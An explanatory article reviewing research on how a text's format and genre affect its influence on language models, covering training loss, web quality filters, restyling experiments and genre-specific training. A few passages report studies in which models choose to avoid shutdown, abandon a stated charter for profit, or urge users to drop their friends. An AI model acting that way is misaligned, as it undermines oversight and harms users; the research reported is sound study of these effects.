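# How document format and genre change a training text's influence on language models

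## Formats, genres and the ways a text can affect a model

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and most of its knowledge comes from the documents its developers train it on. The same information can appear in many kinds of document. For example, water boils at about 90 °C at an altitude of 3,000 metres. An encyclopedia entry would state this in one sentence. A how-to guide for mountain cooks would tell the reader to cook beans longer because the water never gets hotter than 90 °C. The specification for an electric kettle would include a requirement that the kettle shall switch off at 90 °C when operating at 3,000 metres. In a short story, a climber might complain about the weak tea at a mountain hut. In a chat, someone might ask why their pasta is taking so long and get the explanation in reply.

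The encyclopedia entry might change a model most, because developers filter web text before training and their filters may favour pages of that sort. Or the chat might, because it gives the fact as the answer to a question, much as a user will later ask for it. The first argument is about which documents reach the model, so it needs different evidence from the second, which is about what training does with a document.

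### How a document changes a model

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program checks how much probability went to the token that actually came. The loss for the document adds this up:

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given all the tokens before it. Better predictions mean a smaller loss. The program then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters (its billions of adjustable numbers) would raise or lower the loss. It uses the gradient to adjust all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Each update uses a large batch of text, so a single document contributes only a small part of it.

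This procedure treats a rule the same way as a line of dialogue and doesn't check whether a text is true. Format still affects what the model learns, because each prediction depends on the words before it. The encyclopedia entry trains the model to produce "90" after a phrase about altitude and boiling, while the chat trains it to produce the same number after a complaint about pasta. In the story, most of the loss comes from words about the hut and the climber, and there is no "90" to predict if the climber never mentions a temperature.

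Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured the effect of single training updates. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, added invented passages to the training data (one was about the fortieth government of Mars), and tracked the probability the model gave to key phrases after every step. This probability jumped when the model trained on a passage and fell again as it trained on other text. The jump was largest for a sentence copied from the passage, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for a conclusion that combined several sentences. On their account, a model acquires a fact by accumulating many small gains, each partly forgotten.

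Developers train language models in stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a recent example. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, trained the team's biggest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. Midtraining kept the next-token objective and added about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, with more long documents, reasoning, code and instruction following. In post-training, the model attempted tasks, a verifier scored the results, and updates favoured the successful attempts. A final round trained it on demonstrations, which are examples of the wanted behaviour. The team also generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text, a kind of text whose format developers can choose.

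The stages of training are not sharply separated. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between the other two, typically with more specialised data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report a midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens after up to 5.9 trillion of pretraining. About 6% of the midtraining data was instruction data, and they joined its messages with blank lines instead of special chat markers, so the conversations looked more or less like ordinary documents. Documents and chats often enter training at different stages, and in chat training developers commonly compute the loss only on the reply. When the two produce different results, either of these factors may be the cause, and the form of the text may have little to do with it.

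### Format, genre, style, topic and content

Format here means the visible form of a text, such as an article, list, question and answer, or chat. Genre is a kind of text defined by its purpose and situation, such as news, instructions, opinion or narrative. Style is how the text is worded, topic is its subject matter, and content is the claims it makes. A pancake recipe belongs to the genre of instructions, has the format of a numbered list, uses a style of short commands and has food as its topic. Its content includes the claim that the batter should rest for twenty minutes. If someone rewrote the recipe as a paragraph, its format would change but its genre would still be instructions.

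The literature distinguishes these terms less sharply. Linguists who study how language varies with situation use the term "register". *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) defines registers as "situationally characterized text varieties" and adds that researchers in language technology more often say "genre" for similar categories. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 "formats", which cover a page's "style, intent and venue". Its formats include tutorials, news articles, documentation and creative writing, most of which would count as genres under the definitions above.

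Wettig and colleagues found little overall overlap between topic and format in a 200-billion-token web sample. They measured it with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when a page's topic and format are independent and 1 when each determines the other. The score was about 0.10, although some pairs, such as documentation and software development, are strongly associated. Automatic sorting does little to separate pages by format. When they used an algorithm to group pages by similarity, the groups matched topic (0.46) much more closely than format (0.13).

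A score of 0.10 offers limited reassurance because it concerns two dozen broad labels, and a news report and a tutorial can both be labelled "Health" without sharing a single claim. Myntti and colleagues also had trouble separating genre from subject when they trained small models on one genre each. Their news model did badly on average but comparatively well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which they think is likely because news covers politics, business and science. Their how-to model did well on PIQA, a test of reasoning about physical objects. Step-by-step writing may teach that kind of reasoning, but Myntti and colleagues lean towards the explanation that recipes and repair guides talk about physical objects a lot. Instructions differ from news in subject as well as form, so an experiment that swaps one for the other changes both.

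Rewriting the same content in another format is the obvious remedy, and it helps, but it is hard to do without changing the content. The kettle clause above contains a command to switch off that the encyclopedia entry lacks, and the story omits the number.

### Four routes

Suppose that a page with the boiling-point fact is sitting somewhere on the web. Its format can matter when a quality filter, a rule or classifier that scores web pages, keeps it or throws it out. It can matter when developers decide how many times to repeat it. It can change how much the model takes from each exposure, and how much of that is left after later training. As a product:

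expected effect = k × r × e × s

Here k is the chance that the filter keeps the document, r is the average number of times a kept document appears in training, e is the effect of one exposure, and s is the share of the effect that remains.

Two of these have close counterparts in the measurements of Chang and colleagues. What they call effectivity is the rise in the log-probability of a target phrase, from just before an update to the peak shortly after it. That corresponds to e. Their retainability corresponds to s, though they followed it only through further pretraining:

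retainability after t steps = (log-probability t steps after the last peak − starting log-probability) ÷ (log-probability at the last peak − starting log-probability)

A value of 1 means the whole gain remains, and 0 means none of it does. Other researchers estimate e with influence functions, which calculate how much one training document changed one output.

The numbers in the following example are invented. The unit of e is the rise in log-probability of the right answer.

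| Version (invented numbers) | k | r | e | s | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | 0.6 | 4 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.012 |
| Chat | 0.2 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.5 | 0.003 |

A researcher who shows a model each version once will correctly find that the chat has three times as much influence as the encyclopedia entry. Another who follows both versions from the open web into a finished model will find, also correctly, that the encyclopedia entry has four times as much influence as the chat.

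The product is a way to sort evidence and should not serve as a forecast. Multiplying averages gives the right average only if the factors vary independently, and these do not. One quality score can set both k and r, for instance. Ettinger and colleagues give an example that discards the bottom 40% of web text by score and repeats the top 5% seven times.

Repetition also changes what each exposure does. Chang and colleagues saw the largest gain the first time a model met a passage. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models on repeated data and found that repeats go on helping while also adding a penalty for overfitting, meaning that the model fits the repeated text at the expense of other text. In the simplest version of their law the penalty is proportional to

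R × M ÷ U

with R the number of extra passes, M the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. Bigger models and smaller datasets therefore suffer more, and the fuller version of the law has each extra pass do more damage than the one before. At some point another pass makes the model worse. Lovelace and colleagues repeated whole datasets, in models of at most about two billion parameters, so their turning points say little about one page repeated seven times among trillions of other tokens. The direction of the effect probably carries over.

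There is also a link between e and s. When Chang and colleagues injected a passage ten times, exact copies at first raised the log-probabilities more than paraphrases did, so they would have looked better in a study that stopped early. But the gain from copies also faded faster, and the two were about equal by the end of the run.

Survival may depend on later training rather than on the document itself. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small model invented facts one after another, either by repeating a bare statement or through 24 varied examples. They then tested whether the model could still use an early fact after learning ten more. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the early fact by 37.6 percentage points, while changing how the early fact itself was taught made no clear difference.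 Fine-tuning on single facts is very different from pretraining on the web, but the result is a reason not to treat s as something a writer can build into a text.

### Benchmarks, beliefs and behaviour

So far, "effect" has meant a change in the probability of a phrase. Most studies instead measure benchmark scores, belief in a stated fact, or behaviour and values. A format can be effective for one of these and have no effect on another.

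Myntti and colleagues averaged scores on nine benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, covering areas such as science questions, common sense and sentence completion. They point out that a model trained on song lyrics was bound to score poorly because none of the nine tests poetry. The choice of benchmark also affects which kinds of text seem most useful for training. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the best training mixture, the one for MMLU leaned towards academic writing and question-and-answer forums, while the one for HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, leaned heavily towards tutorials.

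In this literature, a model believes a statement if it answers as if the statement were true. A model can recite a statement without being able to use it. One of the invented facts in the study by O'Neill and colleagues is that the metal zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model may repeat this correctly and still give the wrong answer when asked whether a zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. They graded answers leniently, accepting any that contained the fact, and strictly, accepting only those that answered the question. The lenient score was 26 to 28 points above the strict one after training on a repeated statement, but only 3 to 4 points above it after training on varied examples.

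Behaviour is what a model does or chooses. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with one option that AI developers would want and one they would not, such as avoiding a shutdown. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training data, cut the rate of unwanted choices from 45% to 9% on the scenarios those documents covered. Average scores on seven capability benchmarks fell by at most four points, so someone looking only at benchmarks would have noticed little. Choosing between two written options is a limited kind of behaviour, and Tice and colleagues describe it as the model's prediction of what an AI assistant would do.

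A model's actions can also differ from the values it states. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on documents about a charter for choosing trading ships, then fine-tuned two copies on examples of such choices. For one copy, 2% of the examples favoured profit over the charter. In conversation, both copies still described and endorsed the charter about equally. When following the charter meant choosing a less profitable ship, one copy followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%.

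*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most awkward case for the four-route product. The researchers trained models on articles, stories and other documents about invented characters. One of these, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. After training on the documents alone, the models never discouraged friendships. When they were then fine-tuned only on the rubber-duck explanations, they began urging users to let their friends drift away. Across three characters and two models, the behaviour left out of fine-tuning appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, and the same fine-tuning did not produce it without the documents. Measuring behaviour straight after the documents would have given an e of zero, so the product would have been zero for any s and missed this effect.

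## How quality filters treat format and genre

A web page has to pass a filter before a model can learn from it. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is far too large to train on whole and contains much spam, menus and broken text. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens from it and reduced them to a training set of 3.8 trillion. Filtering sets k, the chance that a page stays in, and in recent pipelines also r, the number of times it appears.

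Developers rarely specify which formats a quality filter should keep. If the filter keeps some formats more often than others, that is because of the examples, ratings or rules the developers used to build it.

### Scoring pages by their resemblance to good examples

To filter pages with a classifier, developers choose a set of documents they consider good (the positives) and a set of ordinary web pages (the negatives), then train a small model to tell the two apart. They use the model to score every page in the pool, keep the top-scoring share and discard the rest. The model has to use little compute because the pool can hold hundreds of billions of pages.

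Li and colleagues compared several filters and got the best results from fastText, a simple text classifier. It outperformed asking a language model whether each page was helpful. They trained their version, which others call the DCLM classifier, on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples. They then kept the 10% of pages it scored highest.

Earlier filters mostly used Wikipedia, books and similar sources as positive examples. DCLM instead took its positive examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of requests and responses for training assistants, and from highly rated answers on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. As *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out, these examples are mostly instruction and question-and-answer text, with little encyclopedic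 or book-style prose. "Instruction" here means a request followed by a response, rather than a how-to text such as a numbered guide to changing a tyre.

FastText splits a page into single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Its internal arithmetic uses vectors, but with two classes it comes down to one weight for each word or pair:

z = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) ÷ n

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here n is the number of words and word pairs on the page, and the w's are their weights. A word or pair tends to get a positive weight if it is more common in the positive examples than on ordinary web pages, and a negative weight if it is less common.

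In an example with invented numbers, a page about cooking at altitude has weights that average −1, which gives it a score of 0.27. After the page is rewritten as the answer to a question, a tenth of its words and pairs are ones like "why does" and "because the", with an average weight of 4. The new average is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 4 = −0.5, which raises the score to 0.38. If the cutoff is 0.35, the filter rejects the original page and keeps the rewritten one, although both contain the same facts. The formula doesn't check whether those facts are true or whether the sentences make sense in that order.

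The choice of positive examples made a large difference to the finished models. Li and colleagues trained models of about seven billion parameters on data from filters that differed only in their positive examples, and averaged each model's scores on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The average was 41.0 with the instruction and Reddit examples, 37.5 with a mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, and 35.7 with Wikipedia alone. In a separate test with smaller models, they replaced a third of the filtered web data with Wikipedia, books, academic papers, code and Stack Exchange posts. This raised the scores of models trained on three less strictly filtered web datasets but lowered the score for their own dataset from 31.1 to 29.9.

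Those results are a good reason to use such positives, but many of the 22 tasks consist of answering questions, which gives an advantage to a filter that selects explanations and answers.

Well-written text can also score poorly under this design. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained their own classifier on the DCLM recipe and looked at the pages with the most extreme scores. Many pages given a 0% probability of being good were well formed and read like news articles, including one that listed companies' donations during the Covid pandemic. Some pages given a 100% probability were nonsense. Seo and colleagues suggest that news is common among the negative training examples and nearly absent from the positive ones, so the classifier may have learned to treat news style as a sign of low quality. They also point out that OpenHermes contains a lot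 of code and mathematics, which nonsense strings of symbols can resemble.

They were arguing for a rival filter and looked at selected cases without counting how often news is disadvantaged. Still, the formula makes their explanation plausible. The negative examples are a random sample of web pages that have already passed some basic cleaning, so they include plenty of good writing, and phrases typical of that writing get negative weights too.

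### Scoring pages for educational value

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced the other influential design. The team asked Llama 3, a large language model, to rate sample web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A small model then learned to copy the ratings, because running the large one over the whole web would cost too much. The result is the FineWeb-Edu classifier. It converts a page into a list of numbers that summarises it, called an embedding, and takes a weighted sum:

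score = b + a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₘhₘ

The h's are the numbers in the embedding, and the a's and b are learned constants. The formula is still linear, but the embedding depends on words in context, so a phrase has no fixed value as it does in fastText. The embedding model can take in only 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, so a long page's score depends only on its opening.

Developers usually keep pages that score at least 3. Li and colleagues count 15 trillion tokens in the original FineWeb and 1.3 trillion in FineWeb-Edu, about 9% as many.

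Style is part of the rating instructions. A disorganised page can earn the second point, but the third requires coherence, and the instructions compare a page at that level to a textbook introduction or a basic tutorial. The fourth requires a "clear and consistent writing style" and mentions textbook chapters and exercises with solutions. The fifth is for easy-to-follow text for primary or grade school with no complex content. Tutorials therefore have an advantage because the instructions mention them by name, and a correct but difficult page loses points for its difficulty.

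Later work reuses both designs. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (October 2026) uses the FineWeb-Edu instructions and adds only the language of the page. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies them to German, alongside separate ratings for coherence and information value. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses the DCLM classifier and a second one whose positive examples include pages that a language model rated as educational. Any preference for a format in the original classifiers or instructions can carry over to these later datasets.

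### Ordinary pages in Wikipedia style

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) is the most direct test of how format affects a quality filter's scores. A language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrote 100,000 random pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. The FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia then scored both versions of each page.

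| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Low-scoring pages that reached 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers pages that scored 2 or less before rewriting. The paper is inconsistent about FineWeb-Edu, giving 6% in the body but stating in the abstract that about 7% of decisions would be reversed. All three classifiers use the same embedding model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

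The average rewritten page still scored only half the threshold. The largest published gain was for a chatty review of a chocolate and rose tea, which rose from 0.52 to 2.76, just under the threshold. An invitation to reply to a haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79. A lesson plan on binary code, which already scored 4.17, fell to 4.15.

A gain of six or seven percentage points is still large compared with the share of pages that normally pass the filter. If FineWeb-Edu keeps about 9% of the original text and restyling lets in another 6% or 7%, k rises from roughly 0.09 to 0.15 or 0.16. This estimate is rough because it adds a share of pages to a share of tokens and ignores pages that fall below the threshold after rewriting. It also assumes a fixed threshold. Under a filter that keeps the top 10%, each restyled page that gets in displaces another, so the gains would largely cancel out if everyone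 restyled their pages.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz repeated the test for FineWeb-Edu with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and rewriting raised the average score in every area. In books and literature, about three quarters of the rewritten pages scored close to or above the median original page. Scores also varied by subject. Science pages scored among the highest both before and after rewriting, so a page on a lower-scoring subject may still be excluded even if it reads like an encyclopedia entry.

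To find out where the high scores came from, the researchers had students rate 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu instructions, with three students per page. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that the large model's ratings are too high, and the small classifier learns to copy them. The gap may be different for the web in general, because the researchers chose these pages from those whose scores had changed most under rewriting.

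It is less certain that Wikipedia style itself caused the gains. The rewriting also changed the tea review's genre, from a first-person account to a third-person report with a heading. It added a closing sentence to the binary lesson that recommended the lesson to educators. The rewriter also tidied up slang and loose sentences. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not compare these pages with pages in another tidy style, such as a news report or a forum answer, so the classifiers may be responding to clean prose generally or to features of machine-written text. They also did not train a language model on the admitted pages, so it is unknown whether including them would make a model worse.

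### Exam questions and short texts

In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested how quality filters rank benchmark questions, a format the filters can favour. They wrote out 35 benchmark items as separate documents, each with its question, any answer choices and the solution. Fifteen came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ten from GPQA (very hard science questions). They mixed these with 99,965 web pages and ranked all 100,000 documents with four classifiers.

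The DCLM classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5% of documents. If a developer kept only that 5%, a pool of 100,000 documents with 25 such items would shrink to 5,000 documents and still contain all 25, making the items 20 times as frequent. Under DCLM's usual practice of keeping the top 10%, they would be 10 times as frequent. Godey and colleagues calculated the factor of 20 from the ranks and did not measure it in a training run. The increase applies only to items that have already leaked onto the web and survived earlier cleaning.

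FineWeb-Edu also ranked the items high, though less consistently. The team's own classifier, built from ratings of accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, gave them no particular advantage. This is evidence that the advantage comes from how developers define quality, and that they can avoid it. But the items differ from ordinary pages in subject as well as form, so the test cannot show how much of the high ranking is due to the question-and-answer layout.

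Leaked benchmark questions could also make a filter look better than it is, since a model trained on them would score higher on those benchmarks. Li and colleagues checked for this by removing passages that overlapped with MMLU and training again. The model's MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7, so copied questions don't seem to explain their results. However, removing copies leaves pages that only resemble exam questions, and these may still help a model with the format of the test.

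Quality filters can also favour short texts by accident. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier with positive examples from OpenOrca, another collection of instructions and responses. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier gave higher scores to shorter texts. Changing the lengths of the positive examples didn't remove this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers chose equally short negative examples. A classifier with positive examples from KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-rich web text, showed no such bias, so the risk comes from particular training sets and doesn't apply to all filters.

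### Removing noise or finding good text

It would be natural to conclude that filters gather up web pages that look like the positives. Nait Saada and colleagues argue that this is mostly wrong. A perfect classifier with equal numbers of positives and negatives would give page x the score

s(x) = p₊(x) ÷ (p₊(x) + p₋(x))

where p₊(x) is how likely the page is among the positives and p₋(x) how likely it is on the ordinary web. Ranking pages by this score is the same as ranking them by the ratio p₊(x) ÷ p₋(x). Suppose that a plain explanatory style accounts for 20% of the positives and 20% of web pages, while solved exercises account for 2% of the positives and 0.1% of web pages. (These figures are invented.) The ratios are 1 and 20, so the exercises rank far higher, although the plain style is ten times as common among the positives.

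They tested the idea by training 350-million-parameter models on data from increasingly strict filters. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose with stricter filtering. If the filters had been selecting text like the positives, the models should also have become better at predicting the positives. With most sets of positives, their predictions improved only up to a point and then got worse. For OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the positives less well than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

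Nait Saada and colleagues explained the pattern by splitting KnowledgePile into ten parts by score. As the filter became stricter, models improved on the highest-scoring tenth, which least resembled the web, and got much worse on the lowest-scoring tenth. They conclude that the main benefit of filtering is removing bad pages. In another experiment, they used the text selected by one filter as positive examples for a second filter. A model trained on the second filter's selection scored 53.8%, while a model trained directly on the positive examples scored 50.1%, even though there were enough examples to train on without repeats.

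They also tested whether the scores measure quality itself. They reasoned that training on better text should sometimes help a model even with worse text, because the model learns faster. This mostly happened when they made the worse text by shuffling the words in some documents, but it did not happen consistently across the classifier's quality levels. They suggest that the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject. The models were small and the classifier differed from those used for DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, but the reasoning about ratios applies to any classifier that separates positive examples from ordinary pages.

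Copying features of the positives therefore helps a writer get past such a filter only if most web pages lack those features. A well-made news article may resemble the positives more than spam does and still have little to distinguish it from the rest of the web.

### Rules that delete technical pages

Most pipelines apply simple rules before any classifier runs. A widely used set comes from MassiveWeb, the web dataset for DeepMind's Gopher model, and checks features such as average word length, the share of words that contain letters, and the share of lines that begin with a bullet point. The rules catch a lot of junk, but they are based on normal prose, so they can also remove pages of equations or code.

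Reflection, an AI company that releases its models' weights, separated mathematics, code and science pages from the rest of the web before filtering and gave each group its own rules. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company calculated that the standard MassiveWeb rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens it kept in each group, about 1.8 trillion tokens in total, or 13% of all the unique text in the training data.

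The percentages cover only pages that had already passed Reflection's own selection, so they measure how much text the company considered good would have been lost, not how much of the technical web deserves to be kept. Even so, they are far larger than any effect in the restyling test. For a page full of formulas, the choice between general and specialised rules could matter more than any change to its wording.

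Filters can also change whose writing a model is trained on. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million self-descriptions from websites' "about me" pages and extracted the writers' interests, social roles and locations. They then applied ten quality and English-language filters to the sites. Some of the quality classifiers acted much like topic filters, and language identification missed English from some parts of the world. People in different occupations write different kinds of page, so a filter that removes a subject or genre also removes pages by the people who tend to write it.

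### Repeating the pages that score highest

A simple quality cutoff treats every page above it alike. Recent pipelines also use the score to decide how often to repeat each page. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages by topic and then by quality within each topic, and repeated the higher-quality groups more often. In their example, the best pages appear seven times, so a higher score can increase repetition even for a page that would already pass the cutoff.

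Sorting by topic first should reduce bias against certain topics, because a cookery page is then compared with other cookery pages instead of physics lessons. Its style then counts for more, because the pages being compared share a topic. This follows from the design, but measuring the size of the effect would take an experiment.

Reflection used the same approach with less repetition. It ranked English web text in twenty quality levels, kept the top nine, and used the best pages about twice and the kept pages about 1.5 times on average. With this schedule, the model reached the same loss with roughly 10% less computation than when all the kept pages were repeated equally. A page in the top 5% would appear about once at most under the original DCLM cut, about twice in Beam's data, and seven times in the Olmo 3 example.

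Repetition requires a classifier that ranks pages sensibly over its whole range, and the two well-known ones did poorly in Reflection's tests. One measure was the probability that a classifier would score a good page above a bad one, where 0.5 is chance. The DCLM classifier got 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu got 0.52 on a small set of deliberately tricky pages, and they got about 0.60 and 0.66 on a sample of ordinary web pages. Reflection's own classifier got 0.91 and 0.95, but Reflection had trained it on labels from its own judge model and used the same kind of labels to decide which ordinary pages counted as good.

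In training runs with the same repetition schedule, Reflection's classifier was on average 1.35 times as efficient as DCLM's at reducing loss on general web text. When Reflection chose examples to train its classifier, the best method included extra pages in rare formats. This suggests that an ordinary sample contains too few of these pages for a classifier to learn to judge them well.

Li and colleagues found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for choosing training data. A page can look excellent to a reader but add little to a model, so a filter should not be judged only by how well it agrees with people.

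### Instructions, specifications and polished prose

Text that follows a question with a direct answer has the clearest advantage, at least under DCLM-style filters. The filters' positive training examples have that form, exam questions rank near the top, and the news articles found by Seo and colleagues rank at the bottom. If a pipeline also repeats high-scoring pages, such text can gain through both k and r.

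The evidence for how-to guides is weaker. FineWeb-Edu's rating instructions list tutorials as examples of good pages, so a simple guide for children should score well. But a gearbox repair manual could lose points because it isn't grade-school material. None of the experiments above compared a how-to version with other versions of the same content.

Filters that rate educational value give polished encyclopedic prose a modest boost, but the news articles show that polish alone does not guarantee one. Godey and colleagues' classifier suggests that developers can select for clear and accurate writing without also favoring exam questions, although the models trained with it scored lower on benchmarks than many others of their size.

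How these filters treat specifications remains untested. The kettle clause from the start of this reference has a number, a unit, a condition and the word "shall". Its score from DCLM's classifier would depend on whether such wording is more common in OpenHermes than on the web, which is hard to guess. FineWeb-Edu's classifier would probably give it a low score, since it explains nothing and isn't suited to teaching in schools. General filtering rules might remove a long specification full of tables and symbols before either classifier scored it. A pipeline like Reflection's might count the same document as science or code. Reflection's training run went through its science data 2.1 times on average and its code 2.3 times, compared with 1.5 times for English web pages.

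Researchers could test this directly by repeating the Wikipedia experiment but rewriting the same 100,000 pages as specifications, how-to guides, news reports and forum answers, then comparing the scores. The test would take fairly little compute because it requires no new language model.

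## What training on one genre at a time shows

A filter may favour a format that isn't good to train on, so a more direct test is to train a separate model on each genre and compare the results. Myntti and colleagues did this with English text from HPLT, a large web collection in which a classifier had labelled the pages by register. They chose a lightly cleaned version because heavier cleaning might remove more of some registers than of others. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. The scores below are averages over nine benchmarks, on which guessing would get about 31%.

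| Training text | Typical pages | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| How-to and informational at once | Pages with both labels | 46.5 |
| Unfiltered mix | All registers in their natural proportions | 45.7 |
| Description (part of informational) | Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2 |
| How-to | Recipes, instructions | 44.7 |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 44.7 |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 44.1 |
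| Informational | Wikis, information sites | 43.7 |
| Discussion | Forums | 43.1 |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 42.2 |
| News (part of narrative) | News articles | 41.8 |
| Persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 39.3 |
| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 37.4 |
| Lyrical | Songs, poems | 35.8 |

The unfiltered mix beat every register trained on its own. Only pages that both instruct and inform did better than the mix, and they also beat both of the registers they belong to. Opinion did surprisingly well, given that few developers would consider sermons and product reviews high-quality training text. News finished 2.3 points below narrative, although most of the narrative text is probably also news (404 billion tokens are labeled news and 545 billion narrative). The minority of blogs and other stories in the narrative text seems to have made a considerable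 difference.

Myntti and colleagues trained one model per dataset. They didn't repeat runs from different random starting points, so it's unclear how much a score would vary by chance. Description, how-to and opinion score within 0.6 points of each other, which is too close to rank them reliably. The nine-point gap between description and lyrics is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Some registers were too small to supply 100 billion tokens, so their models were trained on repeated data. Training made 1.4 passes over the how-to and informational hybrid, 3.1 over speech and about five over lyrics. Myntti and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to four passes did little harm, and their lyrics model was already doing badly on its first pass. The hybrid model did best despite the repetition. Repetition may have slightly hurt the speech model's performance, but it doesn't explain the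 ranking.

### Mixing the better genres

Myntti and colleagues then combined the registers that had done well, in equal parts, and again trained on 100 billion tokens. A mix of the hybrid pages, how-to and description scored 46.6%. Adding opinion raised the score to 47.5%. Adding narrative next lowered it to 47.2%, adding discussion lowered it to 46.4%, and adding speech left it at 46.5%. A model trained on FineWeb, a much more thoroughly cleaned dataset, scored 46.6%. Choosing by genre therefore did at least as well as careful cleaning, at this size and on these tests.

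Adding a genre to the mix also reduced the shares of the others. Adding discussion text cut how-to, description and the other genres from a fifth of the mix to a sixth each, so forum text may be harmful or may just be less useful than the text it replaced. The evidence that opinion text helps is stronger, because the average score rose even though the other three genres each fell from a third of the mix to a quarter. Much of the improvement came on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, where the model trained only on opinion text had also done well.

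The mixes had an advantage over the unfiltered baseline, however, because Myntti and colleagues chose which genres to combine by their scores on nine benchmarks and then tested the mixes on the same nine. Some of the gain may come from tailoring the mixes to those benchmarks.

### Benchmarks made from how-to pages

The averages hide big differences between benchmarks. The how-to model beat almost all the others on PIQA, which tests physical reasoning, and on HellaSwag, which tests sentence completion. It was among the worst on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, which require world knowledge. The informational model led on MMLU and on both sets of school science questions. Narrative text helped with social situations and with working out who a pronoun refers to, but the narrative model barely beat guessing on the harder science questions.

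The how-to result looks less impressive because about two thirds of HellaSwag's questions come from how-to articles. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) takes its passages from WikiHow, an online how-to manual, and from video captions. WikiHow supplied 45,000 of the 70,000 items, including 6,800 of the 10,000 in the validation set that developers commonly use. In these items, a model reads up to three sentences of an article and has to pick the real continuation from four candidates. The three wrong ones are machine-written, and the researchers selected them because they fooled other models. A model that trains on how-to pages therefore gets direct practice at predicting the kind of passage that is the right answer. Its training data may even include some of the same articles. Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that leaked test material could be concentrated in particular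 registers.

*PIQA* has a looser connection to its source. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) showed paid writers a page from Instructables, a site where people post instructions for craft, cooking and repair projects. Each writer used the page as inspiration for two new tasks, and for each task wrote a goal, a solution and a similar solution that would fail. One goal is to separate an egg white from the yolk with a water bottle, and the correct solution is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and let go. The writers were told not to summarise the page, so the text is new, but it still reads like a tip from a how-to site.

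Two of the nine benchmarks, HellaSwag and PIQA, could account for the how-to model's entire lead over the news model. The lead averages 2.9 points per test, or about 26 points in total, so a lead of 13 points on each of these two would be enough. Myntti and colleagues show the separate scores only in charts, so it is hard to tell how much these two contribute. Anyone who reruns the experiment could report HellaSwag's WikiHow and video items separately, as Zellers and colleagues did in 2019. If how-to text teaches a general skill at predicting what happens next, it should raise scores on both kinds of item.

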